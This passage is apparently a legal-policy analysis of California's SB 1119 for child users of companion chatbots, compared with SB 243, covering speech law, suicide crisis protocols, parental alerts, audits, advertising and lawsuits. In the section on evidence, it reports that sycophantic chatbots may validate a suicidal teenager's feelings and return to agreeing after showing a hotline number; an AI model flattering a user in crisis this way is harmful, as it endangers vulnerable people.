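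The argument for First Amendment protection starts from the rights of people, and Sunstein himself accepts that restricting AI speech might violate them. Eugene Volokh and colleagues, whom the staff also quoted, think that AI output may carry the views of people who deliberately shape it. Developers shape it through training and written instructions, and section 21812(d)(5) requires them to shape it further. An operator could argue that its chatbot is not operating on its own when its employees have decided how it should talk to a grieving teenager. The majority in *Moody* also generally affirmed that platforms' editorial decisions have First Amendment protection when algorithms carry them out.

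Children have speech rights, including a right to receive information. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors. The committee's staff doubted that courts would extend that right to text from a machine built to keep a child engaged. They added that the bill generally covered abhorrent content that an adult could be held criminally or civilly liable for saying to a child.

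That is true of obscene material and encouragement of suicide, but not of the whole list. An adult who praises a child's drawing too much, or tells her he understands her better than anyone, has usually broken no law. The clauses on flattery, special relationships and emotional reliance are therefore the most open to legal challenge, and those on obscenity are the least. The state could also defend the clauses on spending and on claiming to be human as limits on misleading commercial speech, which the government may prohibit.

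Neither judiciary committee examined these differences. *Companion chatbots* (2026), the Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the nearly identical AB 2023, discusses the First Amendment only in relation to notices and advertising. The Assembly Committee on Judiciary considered only the disclosures that SB 1119 requires operators to make.

Courts have given little guidance so far on how the First Amendment applies to chatbots. In May 2025 a Florida judge rejected Character.AI's First Amendment defense in a lawsuit over the death of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old who had developed a romantic relationship with one of its chatbots. The judge let the case proceed on a product liability theory, but the parties later settled, so there is no appellate ruling. That case also concerned liability for a death, whereas a law that lists prohibited kinds of conversation in advance restricts speech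 more directly.

The two recent California disputes over children's online safety are only partly relevant. In August 2026 Judge Davila refused to block the state's limits on addictive feeds, but those limits govern how a company arranges other people's posts, not what a chatbot says. Legislative staff disagree about what the Ninth Circuit held in 2026 on the Age-Appropriate Design Code. The Senate committee reported that the court had rejected a challenge to the whole law as a content-based restriction, while the Assembly committee wrote that the court had blocked the law on that ground. The Senate's account fits better with the court's decision to let the age-estimation requirement stand for now. Neither version would decide a challenge to section 21812(d)(5), which regulates content more directly than the Code does.

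If a court struck down one clause of SB 1119, section 4 of the act (in the text on GovBuddy) would preserve the rest. The obscenity rule would therefore survive if the flattery rule failed. But the deletion of section 22602(c)(3) would probably survive too, even if a court blocked all of section 21812(d)(5). Children would then have neither SB 243's limit on sexual content nor its replacement, unless the legislature acted again.

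## Suicide and self-harm protocols

SB 1119 leaves SB 243's rules on suicide and self-harm in force for users of every age and adds a second set for children. From 1 July 2027, an operator that admits children must have a crisis protocol designed for them, and it must act if it determines that a child is in imminent danger. It may tell a parent, but connecting the child directly to a crisis line is enough.

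### The protocol for every user

Section 22602(b) bars an operator from letting its chatbot engage with anyone unless the operator maintains a protocol for preventing "suicidal ideation, suicide, or self-harm content". If a user expresses suicidal thoughts, the operator must refer the user to a crisis service, such as a hotline or text line. This duty applies to users of any age, so it protects people Adam's Law mostly leaves out: adults, students using a college's own chatbot, and children who gave a false age to enter an adults-only service.

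The older rule is also stricter in one respect. SB 1119's protocol must "mitigate any material risk" that the chatbot will generate a statement that promotes suicide or self-harm to a child. SB 243's protocol must prevent suicide and self-harm content, whether or not it promotes either. Read literally, that could include a chatbot's explanation of how *Romeo and Juliet* ends. A court would probably read it more narrowly, since the literal reading would also cover a referral to a suicide hotline.

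### What operators have published

SB 243 requires operators to publish "details" of the protocol on their websites but does not specify how much detail. The *Safety Protocols* page for MatchWell, an app for adults, is brief. If the app detects signs of self-harm, it blocks the chatbot's reply and tells the user how to reach 988, the national suicide and crisis line, or a crisis text line. The page also lists "filters to prevent harmful or explicit responses" but gives very little information about whether they work.

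Some larger companies changed their products before SB 243 took effect. In October 2025, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model to respond better to people in distress, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Character.AI tighten safety after chatbot-linked suicides* (2025). The company said it had worked with mental health experts to train the model to calm situations and direct people to real-world help. It had already introduced linked accounts for parents and a system that sends dangerous conversations to human reviewers. According to a California Legislature analysis for the 1 July hearing, Character.AI also introduced crisis resources, and Snap added mental health resources to relevant searches.

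These descriptions show what the companies built, but they do not show how often it works.

### The evidence legislators had

In an analysis for a hearing on 16 June, the staff of California's Assembly Judiciary Committee wrote that many companion chatbots had no protocol for detecting or responding to suicidal thoughts, and that users could often manipulate the ones that claimed to have safeguards. They cited news reports of individual conversations. The privacy committee's staff quoted Minnesota's attorney general, who wrote that several studies had found that chatbots could benefit users overall, but that investigations by journalists and clinicians suggested their responses were not reliably good or safe.

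Neither committee's analysis estimates how often chatbots mishandle a crisis. The cases they describe are serious enough to justify a law, but journalists and lawyers mostly hear about conversations that went wrong, so these cases cannot show how common the failures are or whether newer models handle a crisis better than those of 2024 and 2025.

The California Initiative for Technology and Democracy blamed sycophancy for some of the failures. If a teenager writes that she feels worthless and wants to disappear, a sycophantic chatbot may validate the feeling when it should direct her to help. If this is right, a referral alone is not enough, because the chatbot can display a hotline number and then go back to agreeing with her. For children, SB 1119 also requires reasonable measures to prevent the chatbot from encouraging self-harm.

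Another 2026 bill, AB 1988, proposed pausing the conversation. It covered users of all ages and, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, applied to statements that reasonably indicate an intent to harm oneself or others. The first such statement would lead to a warning and a referral to 988. A second within 72 hours would start a pause during which the chatbot could not reply, according to a California Legislature analysis for a hearing on 21 April.

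SB 1119 does not require a chatbot to pause the conversation during a crisis. A pause would stop the chatbot from making things worse, but it could also cut off someone who was relying on the conversation and had nobody else to talk to. SB 1119's crisis protocol covers only harm to the child, so a threat against a classmate would not trigger it.

### Yearly reports to the Office of Suicide Prevention

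SB 1119 does not change section 22603, which requires every operator to report to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention each year, starting on 1 July 2027. Under the text of SB 243 from the California Legislature, the report must contain:

- the number of crisis referrals the operator issued in the preceding calendar year;
- its protocols for detecting, removing and responding to suicidal ideation by users;
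- its protocols for prohibiting chatbot responses about suicidal ideation or actions.

The report must not identify users, and the office must post data from it online. The first reports will presumably cover 2026, so operators should have been counting referrals since SB 243 took effect.

The referral count will be hard to interpret. An operator with many referrals might have many users in distress, a sensitive detection system, or a lot of users. Dividing referrals by the number of users would help, but the report "shall include only" the listed information, which does not include the number of users. The reports also will not separate children from adults, so they cannot show directly whether SB 1119's protocol for children, which starts on the same day as the reporting duty, makes any difference.

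According to a California Legislature analysis of an earlier version of SB 243, that version would have required operators to report how often suicidal ideation came up, including when the chatbot had prompted it. That data would have been more useful than a count of referrals, which doesn't show how the chatbot itself behaved.

The final law still requires "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation", even though operators no longer have to report a measurement of it. The requirement may be left over from the earlier version. The Daily Journal noted that SB 243 gives no guidance on which methods are suitable.

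### The added protocol for children

Section 21812(d)(1), in the chaptered text on GovBuddy, requires operators that admit children to have a documented crisis response protocol with three parts:

1. The service must offer timely support that clearly refers the child to an appropriate crisis service.
2. If the operator determines that there is a "credible and imminent threat" of suicide or self-harm by the child, it must notify a linked parent, give the child direct access to a crisis line, or do both.
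3. If the child's account is linked to a parent's, the operator must explain to the child, in language suited to the child's age, that a parent may be notified.

The operator must also summarize its crisis protocol in the child safety policy on its website (section 21812(c)). One message can satisfy the referral duties in both laws, so operators will not need to show a child two hotline notices.

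The second part is the main addition, and it depends on the operator's determination. SB 1119 does not define "credible" or "imminent", and it does not require a person to make the decision. In April the California Chamber of Commerce and its allies complained that the bill lacked clear standards for crisis response, particularly in real-time conversations. The complaint was reasonable, because a 13-year-old who writes "I'm going to die if I fail this test" is probably exaggerating, but the operator has to judge that from the surrounding conversation, often within seconds.

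Large operators will have to rely on software for most of these decisions. The privacy committee's staff cited a Wall Street Journal report that roughly 560,000 of OpenAI's weekly users may show signs of emergencies related to psychosis or mania, according to the company's data. The figure includes adults and does not measure suicide risk, but it gives an idea of how many conversations might need attention.

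An operator that never looked for threats might argue that it had never "determined" that one existed. This argument should fail, because a crisis response protocol needs some way to identify a crisis. But an operator that looks for threats and sets too high a threshold for finding one would be harder to challenge.

### Whether the operator must tell a parent

When a threat of self-harm is credible and imminent, the operator must do at least one of two things, as Eichen and Leong correctly read the section: alert a linked parent, or connect the child directly to 988 or a similar crisis line. The California State Senate's press release on the bill's passage overstates this duty by describing "provisions requiring notice to a parent" in that situation.

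In practice, nearly every operator will have to build the connection to a crisis line, because it is the only option for the many children who will have no linked parent. The same connection satisfies the law for children who do have a linked parent, so notifying parents before any harm occurs is close to voluntary.

The requirement to offer a connection may not add much to an ordinary referral. The law requires "streamlined access to connect directly" with a helpline, or a way to connect through the child's device. On a phone, a button that starts a call or text would probably be enough. That is still better than a number the child has to copy down, since someone in a crisis may give up at a small obstacle.

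If the operator chooses to notify a parent, it must do so as soon as practicable, but only if the notice "does not risk a threat of serious harm to the child". Suppose a girl has told the chatbot that her father, whose account is linked to hers, beats her. The operator should not alert him, so it must connect her to a crisis line instead. The exception protects her only if the operator knows about the danger, and it may know only what she has typed about her family. The law doesn't specify whether "serious harm" includes, for example, a parent throwing a gay teenager out of the house after reading an alert. It probably should, because homelessness is so dangerous for a teenager who is already suicidal.

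The operator must also tell the child that it is notifying the parent. The law does not require it to tell the child before the parent, but doing so would often be wise, because the child could then warn the operator if, for example, her father is the problem. However, a child who is told first might leave the conversation or harm herself before anyone reaches her.

In the general warning, operators must tell children with linked accounts that a parent may be notified if the chatbot detects "potential risks to the child's safety or well-being", which is much broader than a credible and imminent threat. A child who reads this might not mention feeling low, even though the law would not require the operator to tell anyone. Operators can reduce this effect by explaining when they actually send alerts and what the alerts contain.

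Parents with linked ChatGPT accounts may already receive alerts from OpenAI about high-risk chats, but not full transcripts, according to ConsumerAffairs' *OpenAI adds new safeguards to ChatGPT amid rising mental-health concerns*. SB 1119 does not specify what a notice must contain, so this approach seems to comply. Parents need to know when their child is in immediate danger, and they can learn that without reading months of private conversation.

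The Assembly Judiciary Committee's staff expected the notices to survive a First Amendment challenge under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), in which the Supreme Court allowed the government to require accurate, uncontroversial factual disclosures that are reasonably related to a substantial interest. A statement that a child has written about suicide fits that test well, but a statement that the threat is credible and imminent fits less well because it is partly a judgment. The staff analyzed an earlier version of the bill, which had no alternative to notifying a linked parent. The final law has one, which makes a challenge harder to win.

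### The 12-hour rule in the June version

The June version of SB 1119 would have told parents much more:

| | June version | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| When the operator must act | A substantial risk that the child may suffer any covered harm | A credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm |
| Deadline for telling a linked parent | 12 hours | As soon as practicable |
| Alternative to telling a parent | None in the committee's summary | Direct access to a crisis line |
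| Exception if telling a parent is dangerous | None in the committee's summary | Yes |

TechNet's letter gave the deadline as 24 hours, perhaps based on an earlier draft. The legislature must have dropped the rule in one of the two August amendments that LegiScan lists.

"Any covered harm" would have included financial harm, serious invasions of privacy and unlawful discrimination. A parent might have received an alert because a chatbot had nearly talked a child into an expensive purchase. Some parents would have welcomed such an alert, but frequent alerts about lesser risks could have led others to ignore a more serious one.

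The 12-hour limit would also have been too slow for a child in immediate danger, whereas "as soon as practicable" could mean within minutes if the operator's system sends alerts automatically.

The greater loss is for children whose danger is serious but not imminent. Suppose that every few days for two months, a girl writes about hurting herself but never suggests she is about to do it. Under the June version, her linked parent would probably have heard within 12 hours of the risk becoming substantial. Under the final law, the operator has to refer her to a crisis service but may never have to tell her parents, unless it learns that she has seriously harmed herself. The drafters could have kept the earlier trigger only for self-harm and added the exception for dangerous homes.

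### After serious self-harm or a death

Section 21812.5 applies when the operator has given notice under the crisis protocol, or when it knows of a child's death or serious self-harm "based on the child user's conversations" with the chatbot. The operator must then notify a parent, if it has not already done so and notice is practicable. It must also preserve, for at least three years and in a form that others can use and export, any record of a conversation that indicates serious self-harm or a risk of self-harm.

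The phrase "based on" is ambiguous. It might describe how the operator knows of the harm or what caused it. On the first reading, an operator that learned of a death from a newspaper would have no duty, which makes little sense because the child could not report their own death to the chatbot. On the second, an operator could deny that its chatbot was responsible and so avoid preserving the records that might show whether it was. A cautious operator will preserve the records whenever it learns of the death or serious self-harm of a child who had discussed self-harm with its chatbot.

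This duty to notify covers any parent, including one without a linked account. It has no exception for a parent who might endanger the child, and the operator does not have to tell the child. An operator could argue that notifying a violent parent is not "practicable", but that word normally refers to whether something can be done. The drafters also wrote an express exception elsewhere, in section 21812(d)(1), so the omission here looks like a mistake.

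If an operator responds to an imminent threat only by connecting the child to a crisis line, section 21812.5 does not require it to keep records, because it has not notified a parent. That changes if the operator then learns of serious self-harm or a death. An operator worried about lawsuits might therefore prefer the crisis line.

An operator may not delete an account while it is associated with preserved records, so a teenager who wants to close hers would presumably have to wait. Her parents do not receive the records automatically, but section 21812.5(c) preserves parents' ability to request a child's personal information under the state's consumer privacy law.

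The privacy committee's summary of the June version mentions no such duty to keep records. That duty would have conflicted with the June version's 48-hour deletion rule.

### One crisis, with and without a linked account

Suppose a 15-year-old boy tells a chatbot at 11 p.m. that he plans to kill himself that night. The operator knows his age and determines that the threat is credible and imminent.

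If his account is linked to his mother's, the operator must refer him to a crisis service and either alert his mother or give him a button that connects him to 988. If it alerts her, it must do so as soon as practicable, tell him that it is doing so, and keep the relevant conversations for at least three years. The alert could bring her to his room within a minute. If the operator gives him the button without alerting her, it has no duty to keep the records if he comes to no serious harm. Doing both is the safest course unless the operator has reason to think that his mother is a danger to him.

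If no parent's account is linked, the operator must give him the same referral and the button, but it has no duty to alert anyone at home, so he may not get help that night unless he presses the button. If the operator later learns that he seriously hurt himself, it must notify a parent if practicable, but it may have only his email address.

SB 243 alone would require only the referral in either case, so the button is a new protection for the boy whether or not his account is linked. A parent might be alerted in time only if the account is linked and the operator chooses to send an alert.

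## Risk assessments, audits and limits on data

SB 1119 requires operators that admit children to assess their chatbots' risks to children, hire an outside auditor and restrict what they do with children's data, none of which SB 243 requires. The legislature loosened these duties between June and August 2026, and no operator has to complete an audit before 2029.

### The risk assessment before release

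From 1 July 2027, an operator must complete a risk assessment before it makes a new or "substantially modified" companion chatbot available in California (section 21812(a)). A substantial modification is a new version, release or other update that materially changes the chatbot's functionality or performance. One assessment can cover a set of comparable chatbots.

The operator must summarize its evaluations of each covered harm and describe its methods. It must cite the public benchmarks (standard tests that any developer can run) and research it consulted, and describe any other tests and any child safety experts who helped it develop new ones. An operator that relied only on public benchmarks must justify that choice. This rule is sensible because a public benchmark may not test the features that make a particular chatbot risky, such as a cast of romantic characters.

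Before release, the operator must also take and document measures that "reasonably mitigate" any child safety risk it has identified. For example, if tests show that a chatbot's safeguards weaken in long conversations, the operator might limit the length of children's conversations and test again.

The bill requires operators to take only reasonable measures against the risks in their assessments. The California Chamber of Commerce and its allies exaggerated when they complained in April that it effectively asked companies to foresee and prevent all future harms. The duty is more likely to require too little, since an operator that identifies fewer risks has less to fix.

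The wording may encourage operators to skip some evaluations. An operator must summarize the results of "any evaluation of each covered harm", so one that never tested for discrimination might argue that it has no results to summarize. A court should reject that argument because the assessment must be "comprehensive", but the drafters could have explicitly required an evaluation of each harm.

According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the June version would have required operators to consider differences between age groups, children's known vulnerabilities, data from actual use and relevant research in their risk assessments. The Chamber objected that a new chatbot has no data from actual use. The objection was fair for new products, but not for updates to products that children already use. The final text drops the list, so an operator does not have to assess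 the risks to a seven-year-old separately from those to a 17-year-old.

### The four covered harms

Section 21810.5(g) lists four kinds of harm that a child's use of a companion chatbot might cause:

1. physical or financial harm that is reasonably foreseeable;
2. psychological or emotional harm that is both foreseeable and severe, judged by its effect on "a reasonable child";
3. a highly offensive invasion of legally protected privacy;
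4. discrimination that breaks state or federal law.

Physical and financial harm do not have to be severe to count, so an operator has to consider whether its chatbot might talk a child into spending birthday money on virtual gifts, as well as whether it might encourage self-harm.

The Chamber found the second kind "incredibly difficult to interpret", because children's resilience varies widely and a child can be any age up to 17. It considered the other three clearer and asked the legislature to tie privacy and discrimination to existing law. The June version did so but kept the standard for emotional harm, which is also in the final law.

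The phrase "reasonable child" may also leave out the children most at risk. A girl recovering from an eating disorder might suffer severe distress from a remark that would barely bother her classmates, and an operator could argue that this is not harm to a reasonable child. The June version partly addressed this by requiring operators to consider known vulnerabilities. Under the final text, the operator would still have to consider the risk that the remark leads her to starve herself, because the reasonable-child test does not apply to physical harm.

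### A chatbot that never changes

An operator must assess risks only before releasing something new or substantially modified. A chatbot that is already available on 1 July 2027 and is never substantially modified may therefore never need an assessment. Its operator would then have no duty under section 21812(a) to mitigate risks, because that duty covers only risks identified in an assessment.

The June version did not have this gap, since it required every operator to complete an assessment by 1 July 2027 and, according to the committee's staff, to repeat it every year. GovBuddy's summary of the final law still wrongly describes the assessments as annual. The Chamber had asked only for more time to assess existing chatbots, but the final text exempts those chatbots' operators indefinitely.

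The gap will probably matter little for large general assistants. Their developers often release several new versions a year, so they may have to do assessments more often than an annual rule would have required. The gap matters more for a small companion app that its owner has stopped updating. The app would still need the safeguards for children in section 21812(d), such as the crisis protocol and time limits, but nobody would have to check whether it posed other risks.

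Many small apps run on another company's model. If that company replaces the model, the app may behave quite differently even though its operator has changed nothing. The operator would probably have to assess the new model before using it, because the definition covers any update that materially changes performance. The operator can do this only if the supplier gives notice.

### The child safety policy

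An operator that admits children must publish a child safety policy on its website and keep it accurate (section 21812(c)). The policy must describe at a high level how the chatbot's design prevents covered harms and how the operator handles age checks, advertising, data, default settings, crises and the 14 kinds of prohibited conduct.

The operator does not have to publish the risk assessment or list the risks it found. It could write that it tests for romantic replies without disclosing how often the chatbot failed. The Chamber had argued that publishing detailed assessments would make companies less candid, because the assessments could become "fodder for litigation". That is a good reason to keep the full document confidential, but a short public list of the main risks would have helped parents choose between products.

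### The audit duty that SB 243 lost

SB 243 originally required audits. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 243 (Padilla)* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 8 July, describes a duty to undergo regular audits by an independent third party and publish a high-level summary of the results. The legislature removed this duty on 4 September, a little over five weeks before Newsom signed the bill.

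The amendments to SB 243 removed the outside audits and kept a yearly report that operators write themselves and send to the Office of Suicide Prevention. Bennett's *SB 243 (Padilla and Becker)* (2025), an Assembly floor analysis, says the amendments replaced audits with "self-reporting", but the July version of the bill already required that report.

The Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group, withdrew its support, citing the loss of the audits, weaker protections, new exemptions and the delay of the reports until July 2027. TechNet later wrote that legislators had dropped the audits after the industry showed their cost and the risk of disclosing proprietary information.

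SB 1119 brings audits back in a narrower form. The audits proposed in 2025 would have covered all of SB 243's duties, including those toward adults. A child safety audit covers only compliance with Adam's Law, so outside auditors still don't have to check the suicide protocol that SB 243 requires for every user.

### Child safety audits under SB 1119

Section 21814 requires the first audit by 1 January 2029 or before the operator first makes the chatbot publicly available, whichever is later. A chatbot launched in 2027 therefore needs an audit by the start of 2029, and one launched in 2030 needs an audit before launch. After the first audit, the operator needs another every two years.

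An operator also needs an audit before it releases a substantial modification, if its own risk assessment shows an increased risk to children. This gives the operator a reason to conclude that the risk has not increased, because it would then avoid the cost and delay of an extra audit.

The auditor must report whether the operator has adopted policies to comply with the law and followed them. The report must include:

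- the policies and practices for meeting each requirement;
- the measures the operator took against covered harms, and its tests of whether they work;
- the internal controls for the children's safeguards and the limits on data;
- any material deviation from the law, with an explanation;
- a detailed assessment of the internal controls, including whether the operator has put senior staff in charge of them and given them enough authority.

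The law gives auditors access to the documents they reasonably need, although the operator may restrict note-taking and require them to read the documents on its premises. It does not require auditors to test the chatbot. An operator with thorough paperwork but a poor filter might therefore get a good report if the auditor chooses not to test it.

In their December 2025 letter, the 42 state attorneys general asked AI companies to let outside researchers evaluate systems before release and publish the findings without the company's approval. SB 1119 does not require companies to allow either.

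Operators with less than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year are exempt from audits until 1 January 2032. The exemption depends on the company's revenue from all sources, regardless of how many children use its chatbot. According to Bennett's analysis, Character.AI had more than 20 million users, who spent an average of about two hours a day on it. An app of that size would be exempt if its operator had less than $500 million in gross revenue, while a large retailer would be subject to audits even if few teenagers used its companion chatbot.

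Section 21814 sets no separate deadline for these smaller operators' first audit. Since the general deadline will have passed three years before the exemption ends, a cautious operator would finish its audit by the day it ends. The exemption does not cover risk assessments, which even the smallest startup must complete.

### What the Attorney General and the public see

| Document | Attorney General | Public |
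|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | No duty to submit it | No duty to publish it |
| Child safety policy | Can read it online | Can read it online |
| Full audit report | May request it "for cause", with redactions | Confidential once submitted |
| Summary of the auditor's findings | Receives it within 30 business days | No duty to publish it |
| High-level summary of the audit | Can read it online | Can read it online within 90 days |

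The operator is responsible for both summaries. One of its officers must attest that the version for the Attorney General is accurate, but not under penalty of perjury. The Attorney General can compare that summary with the full report only by requesting the report "for cause", a term the law does not define. A suspicious summary or a series of complaints from parents would probably be enough.

Parents will learn less from the "high-level summary." A summary that describes the results should at least disclose a serious failure, but the law does not specify how much detail it must contain.

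### AB 1405 and the two versions of section 21814

One of the two versions of section 21814 was written to accompany AB 1405, Bauer-Kahan's bill on AI auditors, and applies if that bill takes effect by 1 January 2027. Newsom signed AB 1405 on 9 September 2026, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). The chaptered text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) has no urgency clause and no delayed date for the act as a whole, so by default the act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and this version will apply.

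Both versions have the same deadlines, revenue exemption and disclosure rules, but they differ on auditors. The version that will not apply has its own rules on auditor independence, such as a ban on operators making the auditor's fee depend on the result. It would also have required the lead auditor to certify the results under penalty of perjury. The digest at the head of SB 1119 still mentions the perjury requirement, although it is not in the version that will apply.

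That version leaves the regulation of auditors to AB 1405. From 1 January 2029, anyone who audits an AI system for compliance with state law must register with California's Government Operations Agency. Registered auditors may not evaluate their own work or assign anyone to an audit who, in the previous 12 months, had a material role at the audited company in the matters under audit. They must disclose in their reports what they could not examine and, where appropriate, suggest how to correct each deficiency. SB 1119 requires neither, so AB 1405 should make the reports more useful.

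However, most operators will need their first audit by 1 January 2029, so auditors will do much of the work in 2028. Auditors do not have to register until that deadline, and the agency does not have to open the registry sooner. AB 1405's independence rules apply only to registered auditors, and the applicable version of section 21814 has none of its own. For the first round of audits, the only safeguard may be the definition of a child safety audit, which requires an "independent third-party auditor" without defining "independent". Legislators could have avoided this by keeping SB 1119's own rules until 2029.

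The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed AB 1405 because it would create a California-specific regime while national and international standards were still developing. The bill partly accounts for this by requiring auditors to follow widely recognized standards only where appropriate ones exist. But if no such standards exist for children's chatbots by 2028, two auditors could reach different conclusions about the same product.

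Newsom's office described AB 1405 and SB 813, a related law on organizations that verify AI systems, as first in the nation, but WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) counts California as the third state with such a framework, alongside Connecticut and Virginia.

### The industry's objections and the final text

The final text answers many of the objections that business groups and accountants raised in the spring and early summer:

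| Objection | June version | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly risk assessments are impractical | Every year | Before each new or substantially modified chatbot |
| Companies would be in a continuous loop of audits | Every year | Every two years, starting with a first audit by 2029 for existing chatbots |
| The legislature should define the audits itself | The Attorney General would write regulations | SB 1119 and AB 1405 contain the main rules |
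| Sharing audit reports with outsiders would expose confidential information | The Attorney General could share them with researchers | Reports are confidential, with no access for researchers |
| Audits and assessments cost startups too much | No exemption in the committee's summary | No audits until 2032 for operators under $500 million |
| Accountants already follow professional rules | The Attorney General would set standards for auditors | AB 1405 accepts licensed accountants' professional standards |

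The changes match the objections closely, but lobbying may not explain all of them. Oakland Privacy, which wanted a stronger bill, also recommended audits every two years. Cost was another consideration. In *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026), the Senate Committee on Appropriations expected "significant" one-time costs for the Attorney General's regulations and "major" annual costs for a public report on the audits. The final law requires neither the regulations nor the report.

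The final law still requires outside audits, which TechNet and the Chamber had both criticized. TechNet argued that these audits do not necessarily produce better safety outcomes than strong internal evaluations. The Chamber said that companies had reportedly spent millions of dollars on a limited pool of outside auditors under the European Union's Digital Services Act, and that auditing firms have no expertise in how technology affects a child's emotions.

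The European example is evidence that audits are expensive, but it does not show whether they made services safer. The point about expertise is stronger, but it matters less under the final law because checking whether a company follows its own policies is ordinary work for an auditor. That focus also limits what parents can learn from an audit about whether the chatbot is good or bad for their child.

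Dropping the public report and researchers' access was probably the most damaging concession. Researchers could have compared audit data across companies and looked for safeguards that work. Under the final law, they will rely mostly on summaries that the companies publish about themselves.

### Advertising to children

From 1 July 2027, Section 21813 prohibits showing a child cross-context behavioral advertising, which is based on what the child does on other companies' sites and apps. It also prohibits using personal information from a child's chat to target advertising at the child. An operator may show age-appropriate advertisements during a session based on the child's age, approximate location, device, or interest in goods or services expressed in that session. The operator must label the advertisements clearly and may not use this information to build a profile of the child.

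Suppose a 14-year-old asks a chatbot to compare tents. The operator may show her a labeled advertisement for a tent during that session. If she tells the chatbot that she is ashamed of her skin, the operator may not use that remark to advertise acne cream to her.

The distinction is less clear if she asks which acne cream works best, because she has then expressed an interest in a product. The law makes no exception for health or other sensitive subjects, so the advertisement would probably be lawful if it was age-appropriate. But the operator could not use her question to show it again a week later, because the exception covers only information from the current session.

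The June version would have required operators to prevent chatbots from facilitating product advertising in conversation. The final law allows this advertising if it complies with section 21813, and it exempts recommendations that the user explicitly requests (section 21812(d)(5)(A)(ix)). Operators should still label recommendations that companies have paid for, because the labeling rule covers "any advertising" shown to a child.

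The California Initiative for Technology and Democracy warned that companies planned to use intimate conversations for advertising, which it called "the ultimate commodification of intimacy". The final law prevents the worst version of this, but companies can still earn money from a child's attention while the child talks to a chatbot.

### Selling and using children's data

An operator may not sell personal information it gathers from a child through the chatbot, even with a parent's consent. Unless another part of the chapter authorizes the use, the operator may use or share the information only as necessary to provide or maintain a product or service the child has requested, to protect safety and security, or to comply with the law or defend legal claims.

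The Chamber had complained that an earlier version covered all personal information about children, wherever a company obtained it, and permitted only uses the bill expressly authorized, even though the bill authorized none. Read literally, that version could have stopped a company from using a child's email address to reset her password. The final text fixes both problems.

It is less clear whether an operator may train a model on children's conversations. The Center for AI and Digital Policy asked for a ban, but the final law does not mention training. An operator could argue that training helps maintain the service, but the better reading is that general training is not *necessary* for a service that already works. Training a filter to recognize signs of self-harm, however, would probably qualify as protecting safety.

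Section 21813 also bans dark patterns, but only in the design of the features and controls that section 21812 requires. An operator could not hide the parental time limit behind confusing menus, but it could probably still give a child a badge for chatting ten days in a row, because a badge is not one of those features. The July 2025 version of SB 243 would have required operators to take reasonable steps to prevent chatbots from giving unpredictable rewards or encouraging more use. Neither law as enacted has such a general rule.

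### Interface tests and incident reports

By 1 January 2028, and every two years after that, an operator must test whether representative groups of children and parents can find and use the safety features (section 21812(d)(6)). The June version required a test every year. The rule is practical even at the longer interval, because a parental control does little good if parents cannot find it.

Operators must also give third parties, such as a teacher or a friend's parent, a way to report incidents involving a risk to a child (section 21812(d)(7)). The June version would also have let people read other reports, so a parent could have learned whether a problem was common. The final law drops that right and does not require operators to reply to reports or investigate them.

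Consumers who get no answer will be able to complain to the Attorney General, who must set up a complaint system by 1 January 2028 (section 21815). Until then, operators may be the only ones who know how many incidents people have reported to them.

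## Who can sue, and for how much

SB 243 lets anyone with an "injury in fact" sue an operator and recover at least $1,000 for each violation. SB 1119 lets children sue over many more kinds of conduct, but they must prove actual harm, and the law sets no minimum award. It also lets public prosecutors seek penalties, even if no child can prove harm.

The table compares section 22605, in the text from the California Legislature, with section 21816, in the text on GovBuddy.

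| | SB 243, section 22605 | SB 1119, section 21816 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can sue | Anyone with an injury in fact | A child with actual harm, or a parent or guardian on the child's behalf; public prosecutors |
| Over which duties | All of SB 243 | Families: section 21812(d)(1) to (5). Prosecutors: the whole chapter |
| Damages | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater | Actual damages |
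| Thresholds | None beyond injury in fact | Financial harm must exceed $1,000; emotional harm must be serious distress |
| Penalties | None | Up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation, or $15,000 for each intentional one |
| Injunctions | Yes | Families and the Attorney General only |
| Attorney's fees | Yes | Yes |

According to the National Law Review, SB 243 made California the first state to let private parties sue over violations of specific safety rules for companion chatbots. Of the 2026 AI and privacy bills WilmerHale reviewed, only SB 1119 created a private right of action.

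SB 243 also lets parents sue for their own losses, because it gives the right to sue to "a person" and not just to a user. Under SB 1119, a parent can sue only on the child's behalf.

### What "injury in fact" may require

SB 243 does not define "injury in fact". In federal courts, the phrase means an injury that is concrete, particular to the person suing, and actual or imminent. In *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a company's violation of a statute is not by itself a concrete injury.

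That federal limit does not bind California's courts, but they may choose to apply it. In *Kwikset Corp. v. Superior Court* (2011), the California Supreme Court drew on the federal meaning of "injury in fact" in interpreting the state's Unfair Competition Law, which lets a private person sue only if they have suffered an injury in fact and lost money or property. SB 243 requires an injury in fact but does not mention money or property, so physical injury or real distress would probably be enough.

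It is harder to say whether a child can sue if they never received a break reminder but suffered no ill effects. The $1,000 minimum suggests that the legislature wanted to help people whose losses are hard to measure. But if every violation were an injury, the words "injury in fact" would add nothing. The better reading is probably that a child must show some real effect, such as lost sleep, and can then collect $1,000 without proving the dollar value of the harm. Courts have not settled how "injury in fact" applies to chatbots.

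### What a family must prove under SB 1119

SB 1119 sets no threshold for physical harm, but financial harm must exceed $1,000 per child and emotional harm must amount to "serious emotional distress".

Suppose a chatbot character threatens to leave a boy unless he buys it a $60 virtual gift. Even if the operator took no measures to prevent this, his family could not sue under SB 1119 to recover the $60. Nor could 10,000 such families combine their losses, because the threshold applies to each child. The operator could keep the $600,000 unless a prosecutor acted or the families found a claim under another law.

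The law does not define "serious emotional distress." In California negligence cases, the term means distress that an ordinary, reasonable person could not cope with. If courts use the same test here, a few bad nights would not qualify, but a breakdown that kept a child out of school for weeks probably would.

Families can sue over the crisis protocol, the usage reminders and related safeguards, the default settings, the AI notice and the 14 kinds of prohibited conduct. They cannot sue over age checks, risk assessments, audits, advertising or the use of children's data.

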